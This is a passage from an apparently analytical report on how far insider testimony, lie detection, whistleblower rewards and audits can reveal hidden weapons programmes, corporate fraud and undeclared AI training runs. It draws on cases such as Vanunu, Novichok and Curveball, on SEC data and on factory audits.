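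Washington had received correct information about the plutonium plant at Dimona. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe a December 1960 American intelligence report that said the site would include such a plant, though later estimates treated the question as open. In March 1967 a State Department memo passed on a claim from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished the plant or was about to. Six weeks later an inspection team visited Dimona and reported that there was no such plant, finished or under construction. Cohen and Burr don't know whether the team had heard about the memo. The human sources were right about the plant, which the inspectors confidently ruled out after seeing only what Israel showed them.

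Some of the people who knew about the plant were in France, beyond Israel's control, because a French company, Saint-Gobain, had supplied it. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, French officials first publicly acknowledged this after Vanunu had spoken. Witnesses outside the inspected party's control may still stay silent to protect their employer, government or reputation.

Israeli security officers had questioned Vanunu about his politics and his contacts with Arab students, but he still got his photographs out. He left Dimona during job cuts and travelled to Australia, where a freelance journalist offered his story to a British newspaper. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) describes how the paper's reporters debriefed him for four weeks and asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons, to check his account for scientific flaws. Theodore Taylor, a former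 American bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript. The scientists calculated that Israel had assembled 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times the earlier estimates.

Vanunu was already a prisoner when the article appeared on 5 October 1986. An Israeli agent had persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years, of which he spent more than 11 in solitary confinement. Amnesty International's *Vanunu case* reports that ten years after his release Israel still banned him from travelling or talking to journalists. In 2017 Norway offered to let him live in Oslo with his wife, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*, but Israel refused to let him leave, and he still can't in 2026.

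Israel's punishment of Vanunu helped to authenticate his story. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* notes that his revelations were not entirely new, but that earlier ones had lacked an identifiable source. It adds that Israel showed how seriously it took him by quickly putting him on trial.

### Vil Mirzayanov and a weapon designed to pass inspection

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents. He measured chemical traces in the air and water around the weapons facilities to make sure foreign spies could not detect the work. He later said he and hundreds of other scientists had been "participating in a conspiracy against the future convention on chemical weapons", according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*.

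A secret decree of March 1983 supports that description. In it, the Soviet leadership ordered the institute to develop binary versions of its newest agents, in which two less toxic ingredients combine to form the poison. CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019) explains that the Soviet Union wanted ingredients resembling ordinary industrial chemicals, partly to evade inspections under a future treaty. An inspector might have found nothing suspicious in a drum of such an ingredient, so people who knew its purpose would have been essential witnesses.

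The work began in the early 1970s. Mirzayanov and another scientist, Lev Fyodorov, described it in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992. Much of the information had appeared in a different Russian paper a year earlier, to little effect. Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, written while the case was still pending, reports that the scientists who exposed the programme had first tried to raise their concerns quietly, but were not free to take them above their superiors. The institute had already fired Mirzayanov for his political activities by the time he published.

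He and Fyodorov also went to Will Englund, the Baltimore Sun's correspondent in Moscow, because they thought Western coverage might protect them. Englund recalls in the NZ Herald that the Western experts he consulted were sceptical. Over the next month he found more scientists from the institute, including Andrei Zheleznyakov, who was poisoned by a laboratory leak of Novichok in 1987. Waller reports that Zheleznyakov had received a disability pension on condition that he kept quiet, which he did for five years.

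The security service arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 and held him for 11 days before moving him to house arrest. In March 1993 the prime minister signed a secret decree that retroactively made his disclosures a crime. The prosecution collapsed in 1994. According to Englund, the United States and Germany were pressing Moscow to drop it at the time. Mirzayanov moved to the United States in 1995.

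Other insiders followed him. Vladimir Uglev, one of the designers of the agents, published his own article in 1993, relying on his immunity as a local councillor. His institute fired him and the security service opened an investigation. These men had worked in the same programme for years without speaking publicly, but several spoke within months of each other soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their willingness to talk seems to have depended heavily on the political situation.

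### What a treaty channel would have changed

Neither man could have reported to a treaty inspectorate, because Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993. Accounts also differ on whether Russia was violating any obligation in 1992. Waller argues that it had failed to provide information it owed the United States under a 1989 agreement, while the general in charge of disarmament told Englund that Russia had followed the agreed rules.

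If a treaty with its own whistleblower programme had covered Dimona, Vanunu might have been safer. He would not have needed a freelance journalist to sell his story, or a newspaper, which showed his photographs to the Israeli embassy for comment. Inspectors with a right of access could have gone to the building above the plant. But Israel's agents reached him in London, so an offer of asylum alone would not have protected him. The programme would also have needed governments willing to act on what he said. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir had reached a secret understanding about Israel's nuclear weapons, and Cohen and Burr write that no American president has acknowledged the bomb since.

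A channel with its own chemists could have replaced some of the sceptical experts in Mirzayanov's case, and its staff could have told him what the treaty covered. He wrote in a letter to Senator Richard Lugar, which the Federation of American Scientists published, that he had at first opposed ratifying the Convention because he didn't appreciate its inspection powers or know that its members could add new chemicals to its list. He later supported it as the best way to control the Novichok programme.

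Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov's article and a year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. In a statement on the website of the OPCW, the Convention's inspectorate, Russia denied having any toxic agents in its stockpiles and said that inspectors had regularly monitored their destruction. Such monitoring can confirm that a state destroyed what it declared, but Mirzayanov's testimony was about agents that he said Russia had kept secret.

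Beri and Baker note that publicity can protect a whistleblower because others can see any retaliation. Foreign attention does seem to have helped Mirzayanov, and a confidential channel might have left him worse off once the authorities identified him, but foreign attention did not free Vanunu. A treaty programme would probably have to let witnesses choose between secrecy and publicity, and be ready to support them if a secret report became public.

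### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, whom American intelligence called "Curveball", left Iraq and sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He said he was a chemical engineer and had worked at a plant that built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly 100 reports based on them. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq. The laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 Alwan admitted he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

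German officials would not let the Americans question the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, and said he disliked Americans. Only one American official met him before the war. That official, from the Defense Department, saw him in 2000 and came away with doubts. CIA officers interviewed him in March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the contradictions they pointed out in his story, and the agency withdrew his reports within about two months.

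Germany had much of the same control over Curveball that Iraq had over its scientists, although Germany was not the inspected party. It decided who could meet him, which questions reached him and how much of his answers to pass on. It may have had good reason, since an intelligence service that exposes its sources will find it hard to recruit more. But the Americans could not watch him answer an unexpected question, and the CIA had worse access to him than the Sunday Times had to Vanunu.

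Questioning a defector directly can make his story much stronger evidence. Suppose a verifier initially sees a 20% chance that a weapons programme exists. If it does, there is a 10% chance that a defector will come forward with a particular story about it. If it doesn't, there is also a 10% chance that someone who wants asylum or an invasion will invent that story. Hearing the story should then leave the verifier's estimate at 20%, even if the same unquestioned man supplies a hundred written reports. If direct questioning would expose 80% of inventors but wrongly discredit only 10% of genuine witnesses, a story that survives it should raise the estimate to 53%.

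Lack of access was only part of the failure. Satellite pictures showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball's trucks supposedly used, and some analysts suggested that Iraq had put it there to deceive them. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said that a German official warned him in 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that he passed the warning on. The agency's leaders said they did not remember receiving it. Powell's speech also used the claims of another defector who seemed to confirm the story, despite an earlier official warning about fabrication by that defector.

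UN inspectors also looked for mobile laboratories in Iraq. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they had found food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of forbidden work. The inspectors could visit sites but could not question the source of the claim, and the Germans, who could question him, had no access to the sites. A joint effort might have exposed him before the war. The false story survived partly because governments found it easier to believe that Iraq had hidden the trucks than that their source had made them up.

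### What cases can establish about detection rates

These records can show that a technician may reveal a government's secret even after it has vetted, watched and warned him. They can also show where reports fail. The 1967 sources were right about Dimona, but the inspectors contradicted them. Frits Veerman, a Dutch technician, warned in the 1970s that his colleague Abdul Qadeer Khan was stealing centrifuge secrets, which later helped Pakistan build a bomb. Nobody acted, and Veerman lost his job. We know he was right only because Khan's activities later came to light.

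The Soviet biological programme continued for 17 years after the treaty banning it before Pasechnik defected, and the Dimona plant and the Novichok work each ran for about 20 years before Vanunu and Mirzayanov spoke. If these cases were representative, three exposures in 57 years would mean about a 5% chance that an insider exposes a programme in any given year. For a forbidden training run lasting six months, the chance would be less than 3%.

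That figure is too unreliable to use in designing a treaty. It is too high because it leaves out programmes that nobody exposed. But the annual rate rises to nearly 8% if the 1967 tip counts as the exposure of Dimona, because the plant then stayed secret for about two years instead of 20. The rate therefore depends on whether detection means that somebody told the truth or that somebody in authority believed it. The three programmes also differed greatly in size, and none resembles an AI project whose leaders have kept the staff as small as possible.

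To estimate a real detection rate, researchers would need a list of violations compiled without regard to whether an insider reported them. They could then record how many insiders came forward, how soon, and whether anyone listened. For secret state programmes, the closest equivalent is a list of those that became known in other ways, such as South Africa's bombs and Iran's plant at Varamin, but it would omit any programme that is still secret.

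## Experiments on lying, coaching and reporting

In a laboratory, researchers can measure how often lies go undetected and misconduct goes unreported, which is unknown in real cases, because they arrange the lies and misconduct themselves. They can also test an assumption behind interview programmes. Baker and colleagues accept that staff might agree to lie to a verifier, but suggest that they "may struggle to do so convincingly".

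### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 published and unpublished documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no special training or equipment. In a typical experiment, about 40 of them each assessed 16 statements lasting just under a minute, half of which were lies. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to believe what they heard, so they recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

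An inspector with these error rates would learn very little from her impressions of a witness. If she initially put the chance that he was lying at 20% and then judged him to be lying, her estimate should rise only to 23%, because she would also disbelieve 39% of honest witnesses.

Hiring experienced questioners doesn't seem to solve this. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reviewed 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no better at detecting lies than students. Participants who felt confident were no more accurate either. Bond and DePaulo later looked for individuals with a gift for detecting lies, but the best scores were about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guessers would have reached, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.

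Time to prepare helps liars slightly. In 15 studies reviewed by Bond and DePaulo that varied whether speakers could prepare, judges found prepared statements a little harder to classify as true or false and a little easier to believe. But the review counted any amount of preparation time, so the result reveals little about a witness whose government has rehearsed him for months.

In experiments, judges who saw a speaker without hearing him did no better than chance, and did worse than judges who only read a transcript. Inspectors should probably pay less attention to whether a witness fidgets and more to what he says, especially where they can check it against other evidence.

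### Questions that nobody rehearsed

An interviewer can compare a person's story with that of a supposed accomplice. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested this on 80 undergraduates in *Outsmarting the Liars*. Twenty pairs had lunch in a restaurant. Another 20 pairs took £10 from a purse and had to pretend they had been at such a lunch. Each pair had ten minutes to prepare before an interviewer questioned the partners separately, and each participant would earn £10 if the interviewer believed the story.

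The researchers could not tell lying pairs from honest ones by comparing the partners' answers to ordinary questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant. The interviewer also surprised the participants with requests such as saying where the nearest diners had sat and sketching the room. Honest partners agreed more in these answers and sketches, which let the researchers classify 80% of the pairs correctly in their best result. With only 40 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

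Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers*, asked the participants how they had prepared. Twenty-six of the 40 liars had agreed on a strategy with their partner, compared with 12 of the 40 truth-tellers; most truth-tellers thought it unnecessary. The liars settled details such as what they had eaten, and four planned to be vague. Ten minutes of preparation was enough for the liars' answers to the obvious questions to match as well as the truth-tellers' did. So if forty engineers give matching answers to obvious questions, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are telling the truth.

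In a later review that is also called *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe other ways to make lying harder. An interviewer can ask for a story in reverse order, or ask someone to argue first for an opinion and then against it. People usually find more reasons for a view they really hold, so a liar may argue suspiciously well against his supposed opinion. The review gives these results:

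| Technique | Correct with ordinary questioning | Correct with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Story told in reverse order | 42% of lies | 60% of lies |
| Unexpected questions to separated pairs | about chance | up to 80% of pairs |
| Arguing for and against an opinion | – | 78% of liars, 75% of truth-tellers |
| Evidence held back until late | 56% of suspects | 85% of suspects |

In one of their experiments, some participants described their real jobs and others described jobs they were pretending to have. The two groups gave equally detailed spoken accounts of their offices, but the pretenders drew less detailed sketches. To detect impostors on a roster, inspectors could ask a supposed chip engineer to draw the room where he works and compare the drawing with the building.

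Later results on unexpected questions conflict. *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) found that unexpected questions helped expose people who lied about a planned trip. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars planned to install a virus on a computer while truth-tellers planned to install presentation software, and an interviewer stopped them on the way. The unexpected questions produced longer answers, but neither human coders nor software found a difference in detail or plausibility between the liars' answers and the truth-tellers'.

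The technique's success may depend on how much of the story is false. The lying pairs had invented a whole lunch, but an engineer on a forbidden training run can truthfully describe his building, his colleagues and most of his working day, and lie only about what one group of chips was computing. Asking him to sketch the office would not expose the lie. The interviewer has to ask about something that would have been different if the official account were true, which requires knowing a good deal about how AI laboratories work.

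Unexpected questions also become less surprising with use. After their interviews, the lying students mostly worried about their answers on the restaurant's layout, and Vrij and colleagues expect people to concentrate on such weak points next time. An inspected party could learn even faster, because under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention its officials sit in the room and could warn the next witness about the sketch that afternoon. A verifier would do better to question many people at once, before they could talk to each other, and to keep changing the questions.

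### Keeping evidence until the end

The most accurate technique in the table requires the interviewer to have some evidence already. For example, if a camera recorded a suspect's car on Sunday afternoon, the interviewer asks what he did that day, then whether anyone drove his car, and reveals the recording only after he has answered. Innocent people tend to mention the drive, while guilty people tend to avoid mentioning it or deny it, and so contradict evidence they don't know about.

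Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 82 police trainees, who each questioned one mock suspect. Of the 41 who had taken a short course in the technique, 35 judged their suspect correctly, compared with 23 of the 41 who questioned in their own way. However, the researchers supplied the evidence, which a verifier would have to find for itself.

An inspector might have power readings showing that a data centre ran at full load in March, although the official log says half of it was closed for repairs. She could ask the technicians what they did that month before mentioning the readings. The British and American visitors to Biopreparat had a similar advantage in 1991, because Vladimir Pasechnik had already told their governments what its institutes did.

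This is also a reason not to show a government the evidence too early. Once Iran had seen the IAEA's documents on its suspected weapons work, it could fit its explanations to them. But a government accused of a serious violation can fairly ask what the accusation rests on, and an agency that always refused to say would seem to be setting traps. The agency could take statements first and disclose the documents afterwards, but it would still lose its advantage with the first witness if an official of the inspected party was listening.

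### Polygraphs and false alarms

A polygraph records changes in breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that if the people tested had not trained to beat the polygraph, tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly. The council was much more critical of screening, in which examiners test many employees who are under no particular suspicion.

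The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners set the polygraph test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would fail too. Examiners could reduce that number to about 40 by requiring stronger signs of deception, but they would then miss 8 of the 10 spies. The Council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening staff. The CIA and NSA still require it for all their personnel, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

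A different machine would have the same difficulty, because it comes from the small number of liars. Suppose that 5 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff are lying to inspectors, and that a test catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of truthful people. It would flag 4 liars and about 100 honest people, so fewer than 4% of those flagged would be lying. The assumed accuracy is higher than that of Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges, who would flag two or three of the liars and nearly 390 honest people.

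Accuracy rates from experiments hide this because about half the statements in most experiments are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's work, notes this even split. In the laboratory with 5 liars, an inspector who believed everyone would catch nobody but still be right 99.5% of the time.

A verifier also can't tell from the number of failed tests whether the laboratory has any liars at all, which may be all it needs to know. An entirely honest laboratory of this size would produce about 100 failures, and one with 5 liars would produce about 103 or 104, but chance alone would commonly move either figure by about 10.

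Scher argues that even a weak signal could be useful as a prompt for further investigation. This seems right where follow-up is easy. If the inspectors could retest the people who failed, and the second test made its errors independently of the first, they would be left with about 3 liars and 10 honest people, which is a manageable list. But someone who sweats when a stranger accuses him will probably sweat the second time too, so door records or computer logs would make a better second test. The inspected government would also have to tolerate a hundred false accusations against its staff.

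None of this helps with people the inspectors never meet. If the government keeps the 5 liars off the roster, even a perfect lie detector would find no lies among the other 995.

### Who else would use a better lie detector?

Scher proposes that governments sponsor research into lie detection and use it when talking to AI researchers and officials who might know of a secret project. He argues that better detection would make interviews and even public statements more believable. But Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detection because governments could abuse it.

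*Assessing lying about opinions* tests a way to improve a lie-detection technique in which people argue for and against an opinion. It mentions authorities who want to know whether government employees "falsely claim to support them". A government could use such a method to remove dissenters from any part of the civil service.

A government could also use lie detection to defeat the treaty. Before starting a secret project, it could ask every candidate whether he would ever report the project, and later ask each member whether he had spoken to the verifier. The government could test its own people whenever it liked, while a verifier would need permission to test anyone. In a high-stakes agreement, better lie detection might therefore do more to keep potential whistleblowers out of a project than to expose the people inside it.

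Software that judged recordings or transcripts would make this kind of screening cheap. Before trusting it, a verifier would have to check that it remained accurate for speakers, languages and subjects that the developers had not used to build it. A program that can tell when students are making up a story about lunch might fail on physicists discussing a reactor, and testing it on more students would not reveal this.

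### Do rewards and protection produce true reports?

Experiments on whistleblowing usually let one participant gain money improperly and another report it. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards for reporting, fines for staying silent and even a simple instruction to report all made people more likely to do so. The effect of the instruction is encouraging for treaties, because telling staff that they must report violations costs almost nothing, but an inspected government can also tell them not to.

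Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, cite an experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo in which money also made people more willing to report, but they note that participants had no way to make a false claim. The experiment therefore could not show whether rewards encourage false reports too. A survey by Bigus and Momsen (2023), also called *Whistleblowing*, finds that in theory rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but can have unwanted side effects.

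The effect of protection on both truthful and false reports has been easier to test. Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, gave each participant 100 points a round. A manager could embezzle, which gained the manager 50 points and took 90 from a third person. An employee always saw whether the manager had embezzled and could report it truthfully or make a false accusation. The manager could then entrust points to the employee, which benefited both if the employee returned enough, or take up to 30 of the employee's points.

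Wallmeier compared two forms of protection. Immunity stopped the manager from taking points from anyone who had reported, and anonymity hid the report until the manager had decided whether to take points. Protection increased true reports and reduced embezzlement, but it increased false reports too. With immunity, an employee who feared losing points could keep them by accusing an honest manager. When employees had both forms of protection, embezzlement mostly stopped, but managers became less willing to trust them with points.

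Mechtenberg and colleagues added a prosecutor, who decided whether to investigate, and protected employees from dismissal if they reported misconduct. The protection gave unproductive employees, whom the employer wanted to dismiss, a reason to invent misconduct. It again brought more reports of real misconduct. However, detection and deterrence did not improve as the researchers had predicted, partly because prosecutors responded to reports less often when employees were protected.

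In an earlier version of the study, Muehlheusser and the same colleagues concluded that false claims weakened the prosecutors' incentive to investigate. The problem eased when employees needed facts, not just a belief, to qualify for protection. In the final version, false claims could not fully explain the prosecutors' caution. Prosecutors may distrust protected witnesses more than the evidence justifies. A verifier could make the same mistake and ignore a true warning because the person who gave it had applied for asylum.

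Requiring reports to include facts would reduce the number of invented reports, but it would also make reporting harder for insiders in a divided project, who may have only a suspicion. A treaty body might do better to accept vague reports and give its largest rewards only for details that inspectors can confirm. It would still have to investigate many reports that led nowhere.

Payment can also reduce reporting. Wallmeier cites a field experiment in which education workers became less willing to report colleagues' absences when they were offered money and the colleagues faced consequences. Engineers on a small secret team might react the same way if their report could send a friend to prison. Wallmeier also cites Schmolke and Utikal's finding that people report more readily when misconduct harms them or the authority that receives the report. A forbidden training run may mainly threaten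 people in another country, so the staff who know about it may lack that motive.

### From students to vetted officials

Researchers cannot ethically reproduce the threat of a long prison sentence. An employee in Wallmeier's experiment risked at most 30 points in a round, while Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for talking. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) compares such games with three other methods, which share this limit. Researchers can ask people what they would do in an imagined case, ask them to recall a real one, or stage misconduct in front of them and watch how they respond.

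In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges were slightly better at telling whether the more motivated speakers were lying, which suggests that high stakes might help inspectors. But when Bond and DePaulo compared studies across the whole field, motivation made no clear difference to accuracy and made speakers seem less honest, whether or not they were lying. An Iraqi scientist terrified of his government could have looked deceptive while truthfully denying that any anthrax was left.

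Experiments probably differ from real inspections more in selection than in fear. Experimenters usually assign people to lie, including people who are bad at it. A government can try out a hundred officials and send the inspectors the ten who lie best. It can also choose people who believe in the project and don't feel they are doing wrong. The hit rates from student experiments are therefore probably too high for a well-prepared state, though they may be about right for a company with a week's notice of an audit.

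The whistleblowing experiments seem more useful for judging the direction of an effect than its size. People report more when they are rewarded for reporting and penalized for staying silent, and there is little reason to think officials are different. The experiments broadly support Beri and Baker on rewards and protection, though they also give reason to worry about false reports. But Wallmeier could guarantee full immunity because he set the rules of the game and controlled every payment, whereas a verifier can only promise it. An engineer whose parents live in the inspected state has to decide whether to believe that promise.

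## Audits where less is at stake

An accountant who reports her employer to an American financial regulator takes a smaller risk than an engineer who reveals a government's secret project. She may lose her job and struggle to find another, but her employer cannot imprison her, and she can sue if it punishes her.

Companies also have less reason to work hard at controlling their witnesses, because the gain from breaking an ordinary rule seldom covers the cost of elaborate secrecy. In the earlier calculation, a violator who stood to gain only 2 units did better by complying than by spending 5 on concealment. Staff can leave, and someone who kept quiet to protect a promotion may talk once she works for a competitor. A regulator also does not have to rely on the company's own list of names, because courts can order former employees, customers and banks to testify or hand over records.

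A regulator can also tolerate delay. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone will talk, the chance of exposure is 65% within ten years, but only about 5% within the six months that a forbidden training run might take. Late exposure is still useful when the harm is financial. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026), reported that it filed 348 enforcement actions and returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 harmed investors in the year to September 2026.

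### Paying for tips about fraud

Under a law that Congress passed in 2010, whistleblowers who voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency received about 27,000 tips that year, awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, and refused awards to another 275.

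About 12,000 of the tips came from two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Experiments had suggested that rewards and protection might encourage false reports, but a large programme also has to deal with people who send a great many reports. The SEC can handle 12,000 tips from two people because it has staff to sort them and loses little by ignoring most of them. A treaty body with a right to three inspections a year would find it harder to decide which tips deserved one.

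Total awards vary a lot from year to year. Whistleblower Network News gives totals of $600 million for 2023 and $255 million for 2024, before the fall to $60 million. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that the total rose to more than $158 million in 2026, for 65 awards. A few very large cases can change these totals, which makes the totals a poor measure of how much fraud insiders expose. Dividing awards by tips doesn't give a better measure, because cases take years and many tips come from people outside the company. In 2025 the most common subjects were market manipulation and fraudulent investment offers, which traders and investors can often notice without inside help.

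The annual report describes one whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped prepare subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce records. The SEC therefore learned whom to question from someone the company had not chosen. UN inspectors in Iraq also had names that the government had left off its list, but they had no court that could make those people talk.

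The SEC's rules also cover whistleblowers who took part in the wrongdoing. In 2025 the SEC reduced four awards because the whistleblower had participated in or profited from the misconduct, and eight because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report. A treaty programme would need similar rules, since most people who know about a secret training run may be working on it. The programme would probably have to penalise delay more heavily than the SEC does, because a tip that arrives after the run ends can't prevent it.

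Many whistleblowers warn their employer first. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*, about 75% of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had initially raised their concerns internally. An internal warning often gives an honest company a chance to correct a mistake, but in a high-stakes agreement it would give the inspected party time to move the employee off the project before the verifier heard from her.

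### Coached workers in clothing factories

Clothing brands and other companies pay auditing firms to check working conditions at their suppliers. These "social audits" typically happen once every year or two and last a few days, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). The auditors read documents that managers provide, look around and interview workers, usually at the workplace. Colleagues and managers therefore know who is talking to the auditors, and managers have often coached workers on what to say about their hours and wages.

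Low stakes alone can't make testimony reliable, because even a small gain can make concealment worthwhile if hiding the violation is easy. The gain from unpaid overtime is tiny compared with the gain from a secret weapon, but coaching workers to hide it also takes little effort. A manager can tell a hundred workers in ten minutes to say that they have Sundays off, and doesn't need to vet them or build a second factory.

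Workers may also lie without any threat from a manager. If a worker tells an auditor that she works 80 hours a week, the foreign buyer may cancel its order, and she and her colleagues may lose their jobs. She is free to quit but may have no other job. A truthful answer also may not reach anyone who will act on it, because the audit report is usually confidential and the auditing firm wants the client to hire it again.

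Some failures of factory audits have little to do with testimony. Nova (2024), who heads the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour rights group, told a US congressional commission about factories that still lacked proper fire exits after numerous social audits for Western buyers. An auditor can check a fire exit without interviewing anyone. The auditors may have been rushed, unqualified or reluctant to displease a client, so the poor record of these audits is only partly evidence against interviews.

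A regulator can make a fraudulent company repay investors, but some of the harm from these failures cannot be corrected later. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers, many of whom could not get out. A few weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified that the factory met an international standard for working conditions.

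### Why auditors left Xinjiang

The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in the country's north-west. Researchers have accused it of forcing many of them to work in factories and fields, which it denies. Western companies that bought cotton or clothing from the region asked auditors to check whether their suppliers used forced labour.

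Some auditors initially treated Xinjiang like anywhere else. According to *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020), the Worker Rights Consortium asked the American certifier WRAP how it had made sure that workers at the Hetian Taida factory could speak freely. WRAP replied that it had taken no special measures. It considered worries about a "repressive environment" to be "misplaced" because the factory was not inside a detention facility.

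Later in 2020 WRAP and four other organisations (RINA, Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD and Sumerra) told The Wall Street Journal they would not provide labour audits or inspections in Xinjiang. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*, WRAP, Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD had previously conducted or commissioned audits there. The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, reports the Journal's explanation that the authorities had detained auditors and required them to use a state-appointed interpreter, who might lie to them, and that workers might be afraid to describe their situation fully.

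*Coalition calls on industry to cease audits in Uyghur Region*, by the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, describes an audit that almost completely avoided the subject of forced labour. The auditors asked only managers about it, and workers could answer their questions only with yes, no or another preset response. Better questions would have made the audit look more serious but probably not more informative, because a Uyghur worker would have had good reason to deny forced labour whether or not she was working freely.

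Withdrawing was therefore a reasonable response. Buyers would have learned almost nothing about the factory from a clean report, but they could have used it to justify buying from there. In 2021 the US Congress went further and passed a law that presumes goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence that they don't. This is close to an adverse inference, and it has the usual drawback that a factory whose workers are free may have no way to prove it.

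### How stakes and power differ

The Xinjiang audits failed even though an individual factory had little to gain from cheating, because the state's power over the workers was enough to make their testimony unreliable. These examples show that the stakes and the power over witnesses can vary independently.

| | Little power over witnesses | Great power over witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain from cheating | An American company that misstates some of its costs | A clothing factory in Xinjiang |
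| Large gain from cheating | Bernard Madoff's investment fraud | Iraq's weapons programmes |

The clothing factory is an imperfect example because the state holds most of the power over its workers. In New York, courts and police can protect an employee from a company, but a factory worker in Xinjiang can hardly ask the courts and police there for protection from a government policy they enforce. An auditor therefore has to consider the power of anyone who might punish the witness, not only that of the company paying for the audit.

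When Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008, his customers believed their accounts held about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. With so much to gain, he had good reason to choose his witnesses carefully, and he ran the fraud with a small group of employees on a separate floor from his genuine trading business. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst at another firm, repeatedly warned the SEC about him. Beri and Baker identify Markopolos as one of only two people in their 30 cases who were certainly not insiders.

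SEC staff questioned Madoff under oath in 2006 and didn't uncover the fraud. He had no power over the clearing house that would have held records of his supposed trades. Investigators could have learned from it that the trades had not taken place, but they didn't check. When a company has a lot to gain but little power over outsiders, the verifier can often bypass its witnesses and ask banks, suppliers or former staff. That is much harder in a place like Xinjiang, where people outside the factory may fear the same government as the workers inside.

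### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

Staff at AI companies can usually resign and find other work, but the companies may have a great deal to gain from hiding a dangerous system or an undeclared training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for outside audits of the companies with the most capable models. Higher levels give auditors more access and support more confident conclusions.

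| Level | Duration | Access to staff | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Any intentional concealment, undisclosed systems or training runs, differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Staff across safety, security, policy and product | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs, problems in areas not sampled |
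| AAL-3, high | Several years | All relevant staff, plus internal messages about safety and security | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties, tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Short-notice interviews and full access for several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

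In an AAL-1 audit, the company supplies an organisation chart and a list of key staff, and the auditors mostly accept its statements without checking them. AAL-2 auditors rely more on their own findings. They repeat some of the company's safety tests and ask staff how decisions are made in practice, but they still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Their interviews could reveal that a safety team skips a required review when it is busy, but would be much less likely to reveal a secret project whose staff they never met.

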